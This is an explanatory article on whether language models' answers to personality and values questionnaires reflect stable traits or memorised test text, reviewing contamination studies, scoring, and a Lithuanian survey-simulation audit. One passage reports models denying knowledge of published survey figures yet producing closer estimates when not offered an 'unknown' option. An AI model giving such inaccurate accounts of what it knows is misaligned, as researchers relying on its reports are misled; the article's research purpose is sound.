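# Do language models' answers to psychological questionnaires reflect coherent traits or memorised text?

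## Questionnaires, traits and the worry about training text

A psychological questionnaire is a set of short statements, each with a scale of answers. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as how sociable someone is or how much they value tradition. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. The researchers show the model a statement, ask for a number, score the numbers with the published key and report the total as the model's personality, values or moral outlook.

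The scores often look sensible, but the questionnaires, their scoring keys and decades of articles about them are on the open web, so they were very probably in the models' training text. A model that describes itself as kind may have a stable tendency to act kindly, or it may only be drawing on training text about the test. There are other possible explanations too, and anyone who runs such a test or judges a published result needs a way to tell them all apart.

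### How answers become a score

Psychologists call each statement in a questionnaire an item, and they call the trait, value or attitude behind a group of items a construct. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP, 1998) is a free online collection of more than 3,000 items, most of them by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. Its 50-item form covers five broad personality traits with ten items each. Two of the extraversion items are "Am the life of the party" and "Don't talk a lot". People rate each item on a five-point scale from very inaccurate to very accurate.

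Agreeing with "Don't talk a lot" counts against extraversion, so the item is reverse-keyed. Before adding up the scores, the researcher flips the score for this item. On a scale from 1 to 5, an answer *s* becomes 6 − *s*, so a 2 becomes a 4. Researchers use reverse-keyed items partly to guard against acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with items whatever the content. If agreement raises the score on half the items and lowers it on the other half, the effect of acquiescence largely cancels out.

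The International Personality Item Pool's *New IPIP 50 item scale* gives a further reason for mixing the two kinds of item and scattering each trait's items through the form. People then pay closer attention to the content and find it harder to see which items belong together. Someone who does see this may tick the same box for every item on a trait. The same web page prints a code next to each item, such as "(2-)", which gives the trait and the direction of scoring. It tells researchers to leave the codes off the form that respondents see, but a model trained on that page has been trained on the codes too.

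Now imagine a published questionnaire with four items for agreeableness, the trait of being warm and cooperative. A researcher puts them to a model, on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and gets these answers:

| Item | Key | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I go out of my way to help people who are having a bad day. | + | 5 | 5 |
| I am patient with people who make mistakes. | + | 4 | 4 |
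| I assume that strangers mean well. | + | 4 | 4 |
| I would rather win an argument than keep a friend. | − | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

The scores sum to 18, and the average is 4.5 out of 5. The researcher reports a highly agreeable model.

A model that answers 5, 5, 5 and then 3 also averages 4.5, although it has strongly agreed with three kind statements and given a neutral answer to an unkind one. A program that answers 5 to everything would score 4.0, which still looks rather agreeable, because only one item in four is reverse-keyed. If two of the four were reverse-keyed, it would score 3. Because the average can hide these differences, it is worth looking at the reverse-keyed items separately in any published result.

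Researchers who argue about such a score use several terms from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Reliability is how consistent the scores are, either across the items for one construct (usually measured by Cronbach's alpha) or across repeated administrations. Validity is whether the score measures what its makers say it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads 70 kilograms is reliable but not valid. Factor structure is the pattern of correlations that groups items into a few underlying dimensions. In human data, for example, scores on the extraversion items rise and fall together, largely independently of scores on the items for other traits.

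A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same construct in the same way in two populations. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, explain this with the model *X* = λ*W* + ε, where *W* is the hidden trait, *X* is the set of answers, λ is how strongly each item reflects the trait, and ε is everything else that affects the answers. Invariance requires that two respondents with the same *W* have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever population they come from. Psychologists check this when they use a test in a new country. Invariance cannot be assumed between people and language models, and Sühr and colleagues argue that it fails there.

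### The questionnaires, and how a model takes one

A handful of questionnaires recur in this research, most often the Big Five Inventory (BFI). The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* describes a 44-item questionnaire with a five-point scale and scores for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The BFI's scoring key is easy to find. OUSHI's *Big Five Inventory*, a page from a Czech university institute, lists the nine agreeableness items by number and marks the four that are reverse-keyed. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* offers the form, item list and scoring key for the newer 60-item version for download. The IPIP scales cover much the same traits.

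The Portrait Values Questionnaire is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, including security, tradition, power and benevolence. Each item describes a person ("It is important to them to be rich"), and respondents say how much they resemble that person. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers the concerns people bring to moral judgements, such as fairness and loyalty. The Short Dark Triad measures narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) chose these three questionnaires and the BFI for their tests because earlier studies of language models had used them often.

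To give a language model a questionnaire, researchers have to turn the form into prompts. Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, did this for an early OpenAI model with a 60-item personality test and the Human Values Scale, a 21-item relative of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each prompt contained the instructions, the answer scale, one item and the word "Response:", and the model filled in a number. The model picks its words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the researchers collected 100 answers to each item at each of ten temperatures, and one per item at temperature zero, where the output does not vary.

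When each item was given in a fresh prompt, GPT-3 rated almost every value as important. On a scale with a maximum of 6, it averaged 5.87 for security and 4.51 for conformity, but also 5.84 for self-direction and 5.14 for stimulation. Miotto and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine a person who holds all of these values at once. When they repeated the test with the earlier items and GPT-3's answers left in the prompt, security dropped to 2.69 and conformity to 2.17 while benevolence stayed high at 5.30, a profile that could plausibly belong to one person.

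The model and the items were the same both times. According to the guidance on the IPIP form, the order of items and the number of answer options matter little for human respondents. But a model's result can reverse depending on whether its previous answers are in its context, so a report that omits this detail is hard to interpret.

Sühr and colleagues compared the same two arrangements, one item per conversation and the whole questionnaire in one conversation. In some runs they also gave the model a persona, with lines such as "I love to hike", because factor structure only shows up when respondents differ, and a model that answers as itself gives nearly the same answers every time. But a score obtained with a persona describes the persona at least as much as the model. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, would go further and read every self-report score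 as a property of the model under a specific prompt, not of the model in general.

### Where the contamination worry comes from

In the limitations of their 2022 paper, Miotto and colleagues wrote that GPT-3's training data plausibly included both questionnaires, in which case the patterns they had found might be artefacts of exposure. A footnote adds that the model might also have learned from the scientific literature what an expected personality profile looks like. Miotto and colleagues borrowed the term "demand characteristics" for this, which psychologists use when human participants work out the purpose of a study and behave accordingly.

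They also wrote that a proper test would use items the model cannot have seen, either from unpublished questionnaires or in new wordings. But they recognised that such items would lack the years of checking on thousands of people that make a published questionnaire trustworthy. The researchers also could not look up what was in the training text, since OpenAI had not disclosed it.

In the August 2024 version of their article, Hagendorff and colleagues complain that many studies take prompts from existing psychology experiments without changing the wording or the order of tasks, so a model may just reproduce familiar text. They want researchers to keep the structure of a task but replace its wording, characters and actions. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) lists this kind of contamination among the standard concerns about such tests, along with a model's lack of lived experience.

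If a model has seen an exam's answers in training, this contamination will make its score too high. A personality questionnaire has no right answers, but a model may have learned the wording of the items, the construct each one belongs to, the scoring rule, and the answers people typically give. Han and colleagues measured several of these separately in 21 models and found clear signs of contamination, but a model can know a questionnaire without using that knowledge to answer it.

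The training text can also be read in the opposite way, as the source of a model's traits. *AI Psychometrics*, by Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, assumes that models inevitably acquire psychological traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the personalities and values that countless authors have left in their writing. This view is compatible with the worry about memorised text. Text about kind people might give a model a kind manner, while text about the Big Five Inventory might teach it how kind people fill in the form. The two effects are difficult to tell apart because both could produce the same score of 4.5.

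### What could produce a score of 4.5

The simplest possible explanation for a model's answers is recall. The web contains completed questionnaires, worked scoring examples and tables of average scores, and a model might continue a familiar item with the number that usually follows it. This is memorisation in the strict sense, because the model reproduces particular text beyond what anyone could infer from its meaning. Rewording an item should easily disrupt this kind of recall, since it depends on wording that appeared in the training data.

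A model could instead recognise that the prompt looks like a personality test and that the items concern agreeableness, then give the answers an agreeable respondent would give. This requires only familiarity with this kind of text, which models plainly have, and no stored answers. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4 a Bosch oven manual as source material, and the model still wrote questionnaire items that resembled a personality assessment. Changing a few words will not prevent this recognition. The item "I am patient with people who make mistakes" contains a construct cue, wording that reveals what the item measures, and so does almost any paraphrase of it.

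Response habits could account for some or all of the score. Sühr and colleagues measured acquiescence on the 50-item IPIP form by flipping the reverse-keyed scores and subtracting their average from the average for the other items. The result should be near zero for someone who answers by content, and it was near zero on average in a sample of about a million people. It was 0.6 for GPT-4, higher than for 89 per cent of the people, and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In the invented example it is 4.33 − 5, or −0.67, so acquiescence did not produce those answers. For the alternative answers of 5, 5, 5 and 3 it is 5 − 3, or 2, so acquiescence is a serious possibility.

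Social desirability bias, a shift of answers towards what people generally approve of, does not leave that trace. It raises agreement with the kind items and lowers agreement with the unkind one, so it can produce exactly the answers in the example. Hagendorff and colleagues also mention cruder biases, such as a preference for words that are common in the training text or for whatever comes last in the prompt. If the last option on the scale is "agree strongly", a preference for the last option looks like warmth.

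Post-training, the stage after text prediction in which developers turn a base model into an assistant, can also affect the answers. Developers want assistants that come across as helpful and patient, and a model that has learned to describe itself in those words will do the same on a questionnaire. In that case the 4.5 accurately reflects how the model has learned to describe itself, but not necessarily how it acts.

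Most readers of such a study explain the results by a disposition, a stable tendency that shows in the model's behaviour across situations. A model with this disposition would stay patient with a rude customer, and its questionnaire score would be another sign of that tendency. This explanation requires self-report and behaviour to vary together, but *The Personality Illusion* is one of the works that found they did not.

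### When meaning alone does the work

A model's answers could also agree with each other because the questions have related meanings, which requires neither memory of a test nor a trait. The evidence for this explanation comes from people. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, begin with a trivial case. Somebody who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will very likely say the same of "Tomorrow is Tuesday". No hidden trait connects the two answers, because anyone who understands the sentences and wants to be consistent has to answer them alike. The same is true, a little more loosely, of "I like to work here" and "I do not want to quit this job".

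They asked how much of ordinary survey data works like this. They used two text-analysis algorithms, both very simple by today's standards, to score how similar in meaning each pair of items was, without using people's answers. They then checked how well these scores predicted the correlations between items in real surveys. In three surveys about leadership and motivation at work, similarity of meaning alone explained between 47 and 79 per cent of the variation in the correlations. Adding which scale each item belonged to raised the range to 68 to 87 per cent (the abstract gives 60 to 86). The algorithms worked on English text, while the 1,649 employees in the first survey had answered in Norwegian, so the effect holds across translation.

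Personality was the exception. Arnulf and colleagues gave a 60-item Big Five test to 5,332 business students, and the similarity scores explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation. They had expected this, because the makers of personality tests try to sample a trait widely and avoid near-synonyms. Most questionnaires that researchers give to models are personality tests, so anyone who cites the study for its large figures should also cite this exception.

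Later work has weakened the exception. Hommel and Arslan trained a language model, SurveyBot3000, to predict correlations from item texts. In *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales*, its predictions for new items agreed with human data at .59 for pairs of items and .84 for whole scales (1 would be perfect). In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models on 249 pairs of personality items, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted the correlations better than the vast majority of the laypeople and academic psychologists who did the same task.

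Neither result depends on meaning alone. Hommel and Arslan's model had learned from human survey data, and the general models may have read some of the personality literature. Still, the algorithms of the time probably explain a good deal of the near-zero figure from 2014. Current models have most of the information they would need to answer a personality test as one consistent person would.

Researchers disagree about how far this undermines questionnaires for humans. The title of a 2024 review, *Measuring the menu, not the food*, sums up the radical position that surveys record how people represent the world in language and reveal little about the world itself. *SEMbeddings* draws on the lexical hypothesis, an older idea in personality research that languages develop words for the differences between people that matter. If "anxious" and "nervous" are close in meaning partly because the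 same people tend to be both, then the words' meanings and people's actual traits will predict the same correlations. An employee who really loves the job will also agree with both items about it. So the finding shows that a neat pattern of correlations is weak evidence for the attitudes people report, because the pattern would appear whether or not they held them. This does not mean that people lack those attitudes.

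This point applies even more strongly to language models, since producing consistent text is what they do best. However, *Culture Blind Leadership Research* stresses that the semantic account concerns the relations between answers, not their level. It can explain why a model that gives 5 to helping people on a bad day also gives 4 to being patient and 1 to winning arguments, but not why it gives the 5. Something else has to determine the first answer, and the meaning of the items can then determine the rest. In people, according to the 2024 review, the first four or five answers to one leadership questionnaire were enough to predict the next forty fairly well. A model that sees its earlier answers can base later ones on them in the same way, which may be part of what happened to GPT-3's values once Miotto and colleagues left its answers in the prompt.

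### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results under three changes to the test. Researchers can reword the items without changing their meaning. They can disguise the test, for instance by raising the same topics in an ordinary conversation. Or they can measure behaviour instead, for instance by having the model deal with a customer who keeps making the same mistake.

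| Explanation for the 4.5 | Items reworded | Test disguised | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of text | Score shifts, as the familiar words are gone | Score shifts if the disguise changes the wording | No link to the score |
| Recognising the test and answering to suit the key | Score holds while the construct is still obvious | Score shifts | No link, unless the model takes the task for a test too |
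| Similar answers to similar meanings | Answers stay consistent with each other | Answers stay consistent if the model can see them together | No link needed |
| Acquiescence | Score holds, but falls if the new items reverse the direction | Score shifts once there is nothing to agree with | No link expected |
| Social desirability bias | Score holds while the approved answer is obvious | Score shifts if the approved answer is harder to see | No link needed |
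| Self-description from post-training | Score holds | Score holds when the question is about the model itself | May match or not |
| Disposition | Score holds | Score holds | Behaviour matches the score |

Rewording the items is the easiest of the three tests, but it does little to isolate the cause of a score. A large drop in the score suggests that the model was recalling the original items or that the rewording changed their meaning. If the score stays stable, nearly every other explanation remains possible. Only the behavioural column distinguishes a disposition from a well-learned self-description, and even there a mismatch can mean that the researcher chose a poor task.

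More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A psychologist who knows the Big Five Inventory by heart still has a personality, and may well answer the form truthfully. In the same way, a model could know the full scoring key and still be patient with customers, because post-training taught it both to act patiently and to describe itself as patient. A single score of 4.5 could also have several sources. The first answer might come from a learned self-description, the next two from consistency of meaning, and the flat rejection of the unkind item from a people-pleasing pattern in the training text.

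## Testing what a model has memorised of a questionnaire

Most developers keep their training text private, so researchers can't search it for a questionnaire such as the Big Five Inventory. Instead, they give the model tasks about the questionnaire and infer from the results what it has read.

A model can do many of these tasks without having read the questionnaire, by inferring the answer from what the words mean. Someone who has never seen the Big Five Inventory will still guess that "is talkative" belongs to extraversion, but cannot recite item 23, which requires recalling the text. Success at a task is therefore evidence of memorisation only to the extent that inference from meaning could not produce the same result.

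### Five tests on 21 models

Han and colleagues ran five such tests on 21 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They used the Big Five Inventory, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad, and ran each test three times.

| Test | What the model receives | Measure | Baseline | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
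| Rebuild an item | Name of the questionnaire, item number | Similarity to the real item (higher is better) | 0.32, from a definition of the construct | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Fill in a keyword | Item with one word hidden | Share of exact matches (higher is better) | None for an unexposed model | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Name the construct | Item, name of the questionnaire, list of its constructs | F1 (higher is better) | 0.20 with five constructs | 0.94 | 1.00 |
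| Score the answer options | Item, construct, options | Mean error in points (lower is better) | 1.60 on a five-point scale | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Hit a target score | Item, construct, options, target | Mean error in points (lower is better) | 1.73 on a five-point scale | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised items, understand the scoring and can adjust their answers to reach a given score. They describe contamination as strong for the Big Five Inventory and the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The five tests support these conclusions to very different degrees.

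### Rebuilding items from their numbers

In the rebuilding test, the language model had to reproduce an item's exact wording from the questionnaire's name and the item's number. An embedding model then converted the real item and the language model's version into vectors *a* and *b*, lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. The score is their cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. A good paraphrase therefore scores almost as high as the exact wording.

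As a baseline, Han and colleagues measured how similar each item is to a short definition of its construct. For agreeableness, the definition lists facets such as trust and modesty. By their guideline, a model that scores near the baseline has produced text no more specific than a definition. The average model scored 0.31 and the definitions scored 0.32, so by this guideline the average score is not evidence that models remember items.

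| Questionnaire | Definition of the construct | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Short Dark Triad | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

Individual models differed widely from the average. On the Big Five Inventory, nine of the 21 models beat the definition, GPT-5 by a wide margin. Han and colleagues also had another language model grade each answer from 1 (highly dissimilar to the real item) to 6 (highly similar). GPT-5 averaged 5.74 on the Big Five Inventory, so it can recite most of that questionnaire by number, or come very close. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.63, GLM-4.5 3.32 and GPT-5 mini 3.07, while the other 17 models scored about 2 or less. GPT-5 averaged only 2.77 on the Portrait Values Questionnaire and 2.12 on the Moral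 Foundations Questionnaire.

The definition is also a fairly easy baseline to beat. It isn't worded like a questionnaire item, whereas the model's reply probably is, and that resemblance could raise the reply's similarity score even if its content is wrong. A different item from the same questionnaire would be a fairer baseline. But the test can also miss real knowledge, since a model that knew all 44 items but had the numbering wrong would do badly.

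Refusals also complicate these results, because Han and colleagues removed them before averaging and some models refused almost every prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest similarity in the study, 0.95 on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, but it refused 96.9 per cent of the time, so that figure is based on about three answers out of 96. Llama 3.1 405B refused 97.7 per cent of the prompts about the Big Five Inventory, so its low similarity there is based on similarly few answers. Any recall result should be reported with its refusal rate.

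### Filling in a hidden word

The keyword test hides the most informative word in an item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asks the model to supply it. A psychologist chose the keywords, and three other annotators largely agreed. The success rate over *N* items is (1/*N*) Σ I(*kₙ* = *k̂ₙ*), where *kₙ* is the hidden word of item *n*, *k̂ₙ* is the model's guess, and I is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

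A correct guess is better evidence of memorisation when the missing word cannot be inferred from the rest of the sentence. For example, "I see myself as someone who is ..." could end in "reserved" or "talkative". Both are in the Big Five Inventory, so even a model with perfect recall would have to guess between them. GPT-5 nevertheless supplied 84 per cent of the inventory's keywords, compared with an average of 34 per cent. This and its recitation of items by number are good evidence that GPT-5 has memorised the questionnaire.

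The average success rate was highest on the Portrait Values Questionnaire, at 57 per cent. Its items usually have a second sentence that elaborates on the first, and a model could often work out the missing word from that sentence.

A model may also be good at predicting the word a writer would choose. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested this on sentences from novels, using open models whose training text is public. He replaced one word in each sentence with a near-synonym. The models found the original more probable in over 90 per cent of pairs, and their preference was about as strong for sentences that appeared once in the training text as for those that appeared a hundred times. So at those counts the preference reflected the author's choice of words, not the model's memory of them. The models were small and the sentences literary, and above a thousand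 copies the preference grew with model size. The result is therefore a reason for caution about keyword tests, but it does not explain away GPT-5's score.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that they have no uncontaminated model to compare with. They instead report the success rate at the 10th percentile of their 21 models, which is 0.16 for the Big Five Inventory and 0.41 for the Portrait Values Questionnaire. But about nine in ten models will always score above the 10th percentile, even if none has seen the items. The comparison can therefore rank models by apparent exposure, but it cannot show that a typical model is contaminated.

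They attribute the stronger signs of contamination in two of the questionnaires to wider exposure. As evidence, they give citation counts of 12,560 for the Big Five Inventory and 7,087 for the Portrait Values Questionnaire, compared with 4,226 and 3,369 for the other two. The similarity scores fit that explanation better than the keyword scores do, since models did no better on the Big Five Inventory (0.34) than on the less cited Moral Foundations Questionnaire (0.35) in the keyword test.

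### Naming the construct and scoring the answers

Han and colleagues use F1 to score how well a model names the construct each item belongs to. For each construct, precision *P* is the share of items the model assigned to it that belong there, and recall *R* is the share of items belonging to it that the model identified. They calculate 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) for each construct and average the results. With *N* constructs, random guessing scores about 1/*N*, or 0.2 for the Big Five. The models averaged 0.94.

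An F1 of 0.94 is far above chance, but a model could also beat chance by understanding the items. The wording of "has a forgiving nature", for example, makes it fairly clear that the item measures agreeableness. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a sentence encoder, a small model that can compare the meanings of texts but cannot write any, to match each item to the construct with the closest definition. The encoder chose correctly for 77 to 81 per cent of items in two personality and two values questionnaires. Large language models understand text much better than this encoder, so they could plausibly reach 0.94 without any memory of the key. Memory may also contribute, but a score on published items cannot show how much.

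In the option-scoring test, the model receives an item, its construct and its answer options, and must state how many points each option is worth. With *N* items and *R* options per item, the error is (1/*NR*) ΣΣ |*s* − *ŝ*|, where *s* is an option's correct score and *ŝ* is the model's. Random scores on a *K*-point scale would be off by (*K*² − 1)/(3*K*) on average, which is 1.60 for five points and 1.94 for six.

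Again, a careful reader could do this without the published key. For example, if the construct is extraversion and the item is "is reserved", strong agreement must earn the fewest points. The prompt also includes a reminder to reverse the scores where an item requires it. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes, with an average error of 0.01.

A model that has memorised the key can still do badly on this test. Llama 3.1 405B had an average error of 2.25 on the Big Five Inventory, much worse than random guessing. If a model wrote every scale backwards, its errors would be 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, an average of 2.4. Llama seems to have done something close to this, perhaps because it misread the task.

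### Hitting a target score

The last test gives the model a target score and asks it to choose the option that produces that score. The error is (1/*N*) Σ |*t* − *t̂*|, where *t* is the target and *t̂* is the score the model achieves. Han and colleagues used the lowest, middle and highest scores as targets.

The baseline is the average error of a program that picks one of five options at random. If the target is 1, the possible errors are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2. If the target is 3, they are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.2. A target of 5 also gives 2, so the average over the three targets is (2 + 1.2 + 2) / 3 = 1.73. For any target *t* on a *K*-point scale, the expected error is [(*t* − 1)*t* + (*K* − *t*)(*K* − *t* + 1)] / (2*K*). On a six-point scale, the average over the three targets is 2.17.

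The models' average error was 0.45. GPT-5's was 0.10 overall and zero on the Big Five Inventory. Han and colleagues had hypothesised that a model that has memorised a questionnaire's wording and scoring could steer its answers like this. But steering answers this way does not show that a model has memorised the questionnaire. A model that only understands the items could do it too, just as a person told to look as extraverted as possible would disagree with "is reserved".

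The study's results suggest that memory matters little for hitting the targets. On the Big Five Inventory, Qwen3 235B supplied only 14 per cent of the keywords and gave option scores that were off by 0.86 on average, yet it hit every target exactly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied 73 per cent of the keywords and scored every option correctly, but missed its targets by an average of 0.28. If success depended on memorised items, Claude should have done better than Qwen. Most of the models with errors near zero, such as the GPT-5 and Qwen3 families, can reason step by step before they answer, which may explain their success better than memory does.

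Target matching still matters to anyone who gives these questionnaires to models, because it shows that many models could produce almost any profile. The test was not designed to show whether models tailor their answers to a profile when nobody has set a target.

### What newly written items would add

A researcher could separate memory from understanding by repeating the tests with newly written items for the same constructs, the kind of unseen items that Miotto and colleagues called for. If a model named the construct of 94 per cent of the published items and 93 per cent of the new ones, understanding would explain nearly all of its performance. If it named the construct of only 75 per cent of the new items, it might well have memorised the published key. The same comparison would work for option scores and targets. It would also provide the missing baseline for the keyword test, because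 a model can only guess the hidden words of unpublished items.

The new items would have to be as easy to read as the old ones. If they were subtler, the model would do worse on them even if it had never seen the published questionnaire. The choice of comparison text made a difference in Nik Khah's test for telling familiar sentences from unfamiliar ones. With the same familiar sentences, the test scored 0.83 when the unfamiliar sentences were lightly edited versions of them, and 0.94 when the unfamiliar sentences were in a different style (0.5 is chance). Researchers could use a sentence encoder like the one Song and colleagues used to check whether two sets of items reveal their constructs equally clearly. Rewording published items to hide the construct is a different experiment, because it changes how much a model can infer as well as how much it can recall.

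Han and colleagues' five tests measure whether models know the Big Five Inventory, but none of them has the model answer the questionnaire as itself. Even clear evidence of memorisation would therefore leave the main question unanswered, because it would not show whether this knowledge changes a model's scores. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the same model's trait scores on published and new items, or train two copies of a small model, one with the questionnaire in its training text and one without.

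### Recall and realistic answers in a Lithuanian survey

One study did compare recall with how models fill in questionnaires, though the models answered as other people. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a spring 2020 survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, with 68 items on attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, with facts such as age, role and sector, and had each model answer the survey in Lithuanian as each person.

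Two kinds of prompt tested recall on 65 of the items. One asked for an item by its number, and the other showed one item and asked for the next. Each reply was scored by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the real item, adjusted for length. A distance of 0.30 or less counted as near-verbatim recall.

The models recalled very little. Qwen3.5 397B recalled the most, at 4.7 per cent, or about three items, and 22 of the 37 models recalled none. Models from the GPT-5.4 and Claude families mostly replied that they did not know. Several Gemini and open-weight models invented plausible Lithuanian items. GLM-5.1 reasoned in English about the work performance questionnaire and produced text that matched the English original.

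Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then compared recall with a similarity score for how closely each model's 100 sets of answers resembled the human data. The score has five parts:

PSS = 0.25(1 − *JS*) + 0.25*r* + 0.20(1 − |Δα|) + 0.20(1 − |Δ*ab*| / 0.5) + 0.10*g*

*JS* measures how much models and people differ in how often they choose each answer, and *r* measures how similar their correlations between items are. Δα is the difference in Cronbach's alpha on the attitudes scale. Δ*ab* is the difference in the strength of an indirect path from attitudes through engagement to performance, and that term cannot fall below zero. *g* measures how well the model reproduces differences between groups, such as managers and other staff. A perfect score is 1.

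The rank correlation between recall and this similarity score was −0.04. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that verbatim memorisation does not explain why some models did well. That is reasonable for the Lithuanian wording, but the correlation adds little support because recall hardly varied, with 22 models at zero and the rest below 5 per cent.

The probe tested recall of wording, which may also be the wrong kind of memory to look for, because the models were shown every item when they answered. Knowledge of how people usually answer the items might have helped them, but the probe did not cover that. In two studies of opinion polls, researchers did ask models about people's answers. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered in every run that they did not recall the published answers to the 2022 General Social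 Survey, a large American poll.

Such denials are weak evidence. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) gave three models the option of answering "unknown", and they declined all 180 requests for published figures. Without that option, two of the models gave estimates that were, on average, somewhat closer to the published figures than their estimates under a neutral prompt. The models may have been making educated guesses, but they could plainly produce more than their refusals suggested. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* makes the same point about a test in which models complete half-finished exam questions, noting that a match is strong evidence of memorisation but the lack of a match does not show that the questions were absent from the training data.

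### A statistical generator does as well

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared the models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that involves no language model. It estimates from real data how often people choose each answer and how the answers correlate, then randomly generates artificial respondents with the same properties. For a fair comparison, they fitted the copula only to data from the 163 employees whom the models were not imitating.

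| Source of the 100 sets of answers | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| The same 100 employees' real answers | 0.89 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.82 |
| Best language model (MiniMax-M3) | 0.81 |
| Median language model | 0.71 |

The comparison shows that a high similarity score requires no understanding of the questions and nothing like a personality. It does not show that the models contribute nothing, because the copula could learn from real answers while the models had only the profiles. The ranking also depends on the weights. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave more weight to the indirect path and the group differences, the best model scored 0.80 and the copula 0.70.

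A simple classifier separated individual model respondents from human ones almost perfectly, with a median score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. One reason is that the models' answers were too coherent. Within a questionnaire, two thirds of the pairs of subscales were so closely related in the models' data that a standard check could not tell them apart, compared with a third in the human data. The models also used less of the answer scale. A typical person's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points across items, against 0.79 for the models. Cronbach's alpha was usually higher for the models than for people, which a researcher could mistake for better measurement.

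The item "I don't like changes" shows where some of this coherence comes from. In a smaller test with 30 of the employees, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė collected 20 answers per person from each of 31 models. The models' answers barely correlated with those of the people they were imitating (0.05 on average). They correlated much more strongly with a line in the profile that said how relevant recent changes at work were to that person (−0.72 on average). Among the real employees, this correlation was only −0.14. One 29-year-old woman had rated the changes as highly relevant to her, yet she disliked change more than anyone else in the group and answered 4 out of 5. Gemini 3 Flash, playing her, answered 2 in 19 of 20 attempts.

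This looks much more like inference from meaning than recall. The models seem to have inferred that someone who finds change relevant will welcome it, and they applied that rule far more consistently than people do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest, similarly, that the model reduces a profile to one broad quality, such as "hardworking", and answers everything accordingly. They present this as a hypothesis because they calculated these statistics only for runs with all 68 items in a single prompt.

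The audit has clear limits as evidence about memorisation. Its items were Lithuanian translations, and a model could know the English originals well without being able to recite the translations, as GLM-5.1 apparently did. The language also affects the answers. When the researchers repeated the survey in English for 30 employees, the average answer to an item moved by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between two identical runs. Most importantly, the models were playing Lithuanian employees, so the results concern how well they imitate other people and do not show whether memory shapes their answers when they describe themselves.

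### Searching the training text directly

Some developers publish their training text, so researchers can count copies of an item in it instead of inferring exposure. Nik Khah used infini-gram, a public index which counts exact copies of a phrase in the training text of two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a related index for even larger collections and uses it to look for test questions in web text.

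Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the items of a psychological questionnaire occur in training data. The closest work is *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which counts a stock phrase that AI systems use to describe themselves in two open collections, the Pile and Dolma. The same method could easily be applied to questionnaires, but many items are too short for it. "Is talkative", for example, appears in many texts that have nothing to do with personality tests. Searching for several consecutive items, or for an item together with its scoring code, would give more meaningful counts.

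Even a high count would not prove that a model remembers the item. Nik Khah compared how easily two models predicted the same sentence with how often it appeared in each model's training data. For sentences with up to about a thousand copies, exposure explained less than one per cent of the difference between the models. Above that, exposure had a clear effect, but the sentences were famous lines, and the effect of their frequency could not be separated from that of their fame. It is unknown whether items from the Big Five Inventory have more than a thousand copies.

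Results for one generation of models may not hold for the next. GPT-4o supplied 36 per cent of the Big Five Inventory's keywords and GPT-5 supplied 84 per cent. The newest models in the Lithuanian audit, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, date from the first half of 2026, and the audit tested them only on translated items. Anyone who uses a later model should run the recall tests again. Han and colleagues spent about 50 dollars on all five tests for 21 models, and the Lithuanian recall probe cost about eight dollars.

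## Testing whether a model answers differently when it recognises a test

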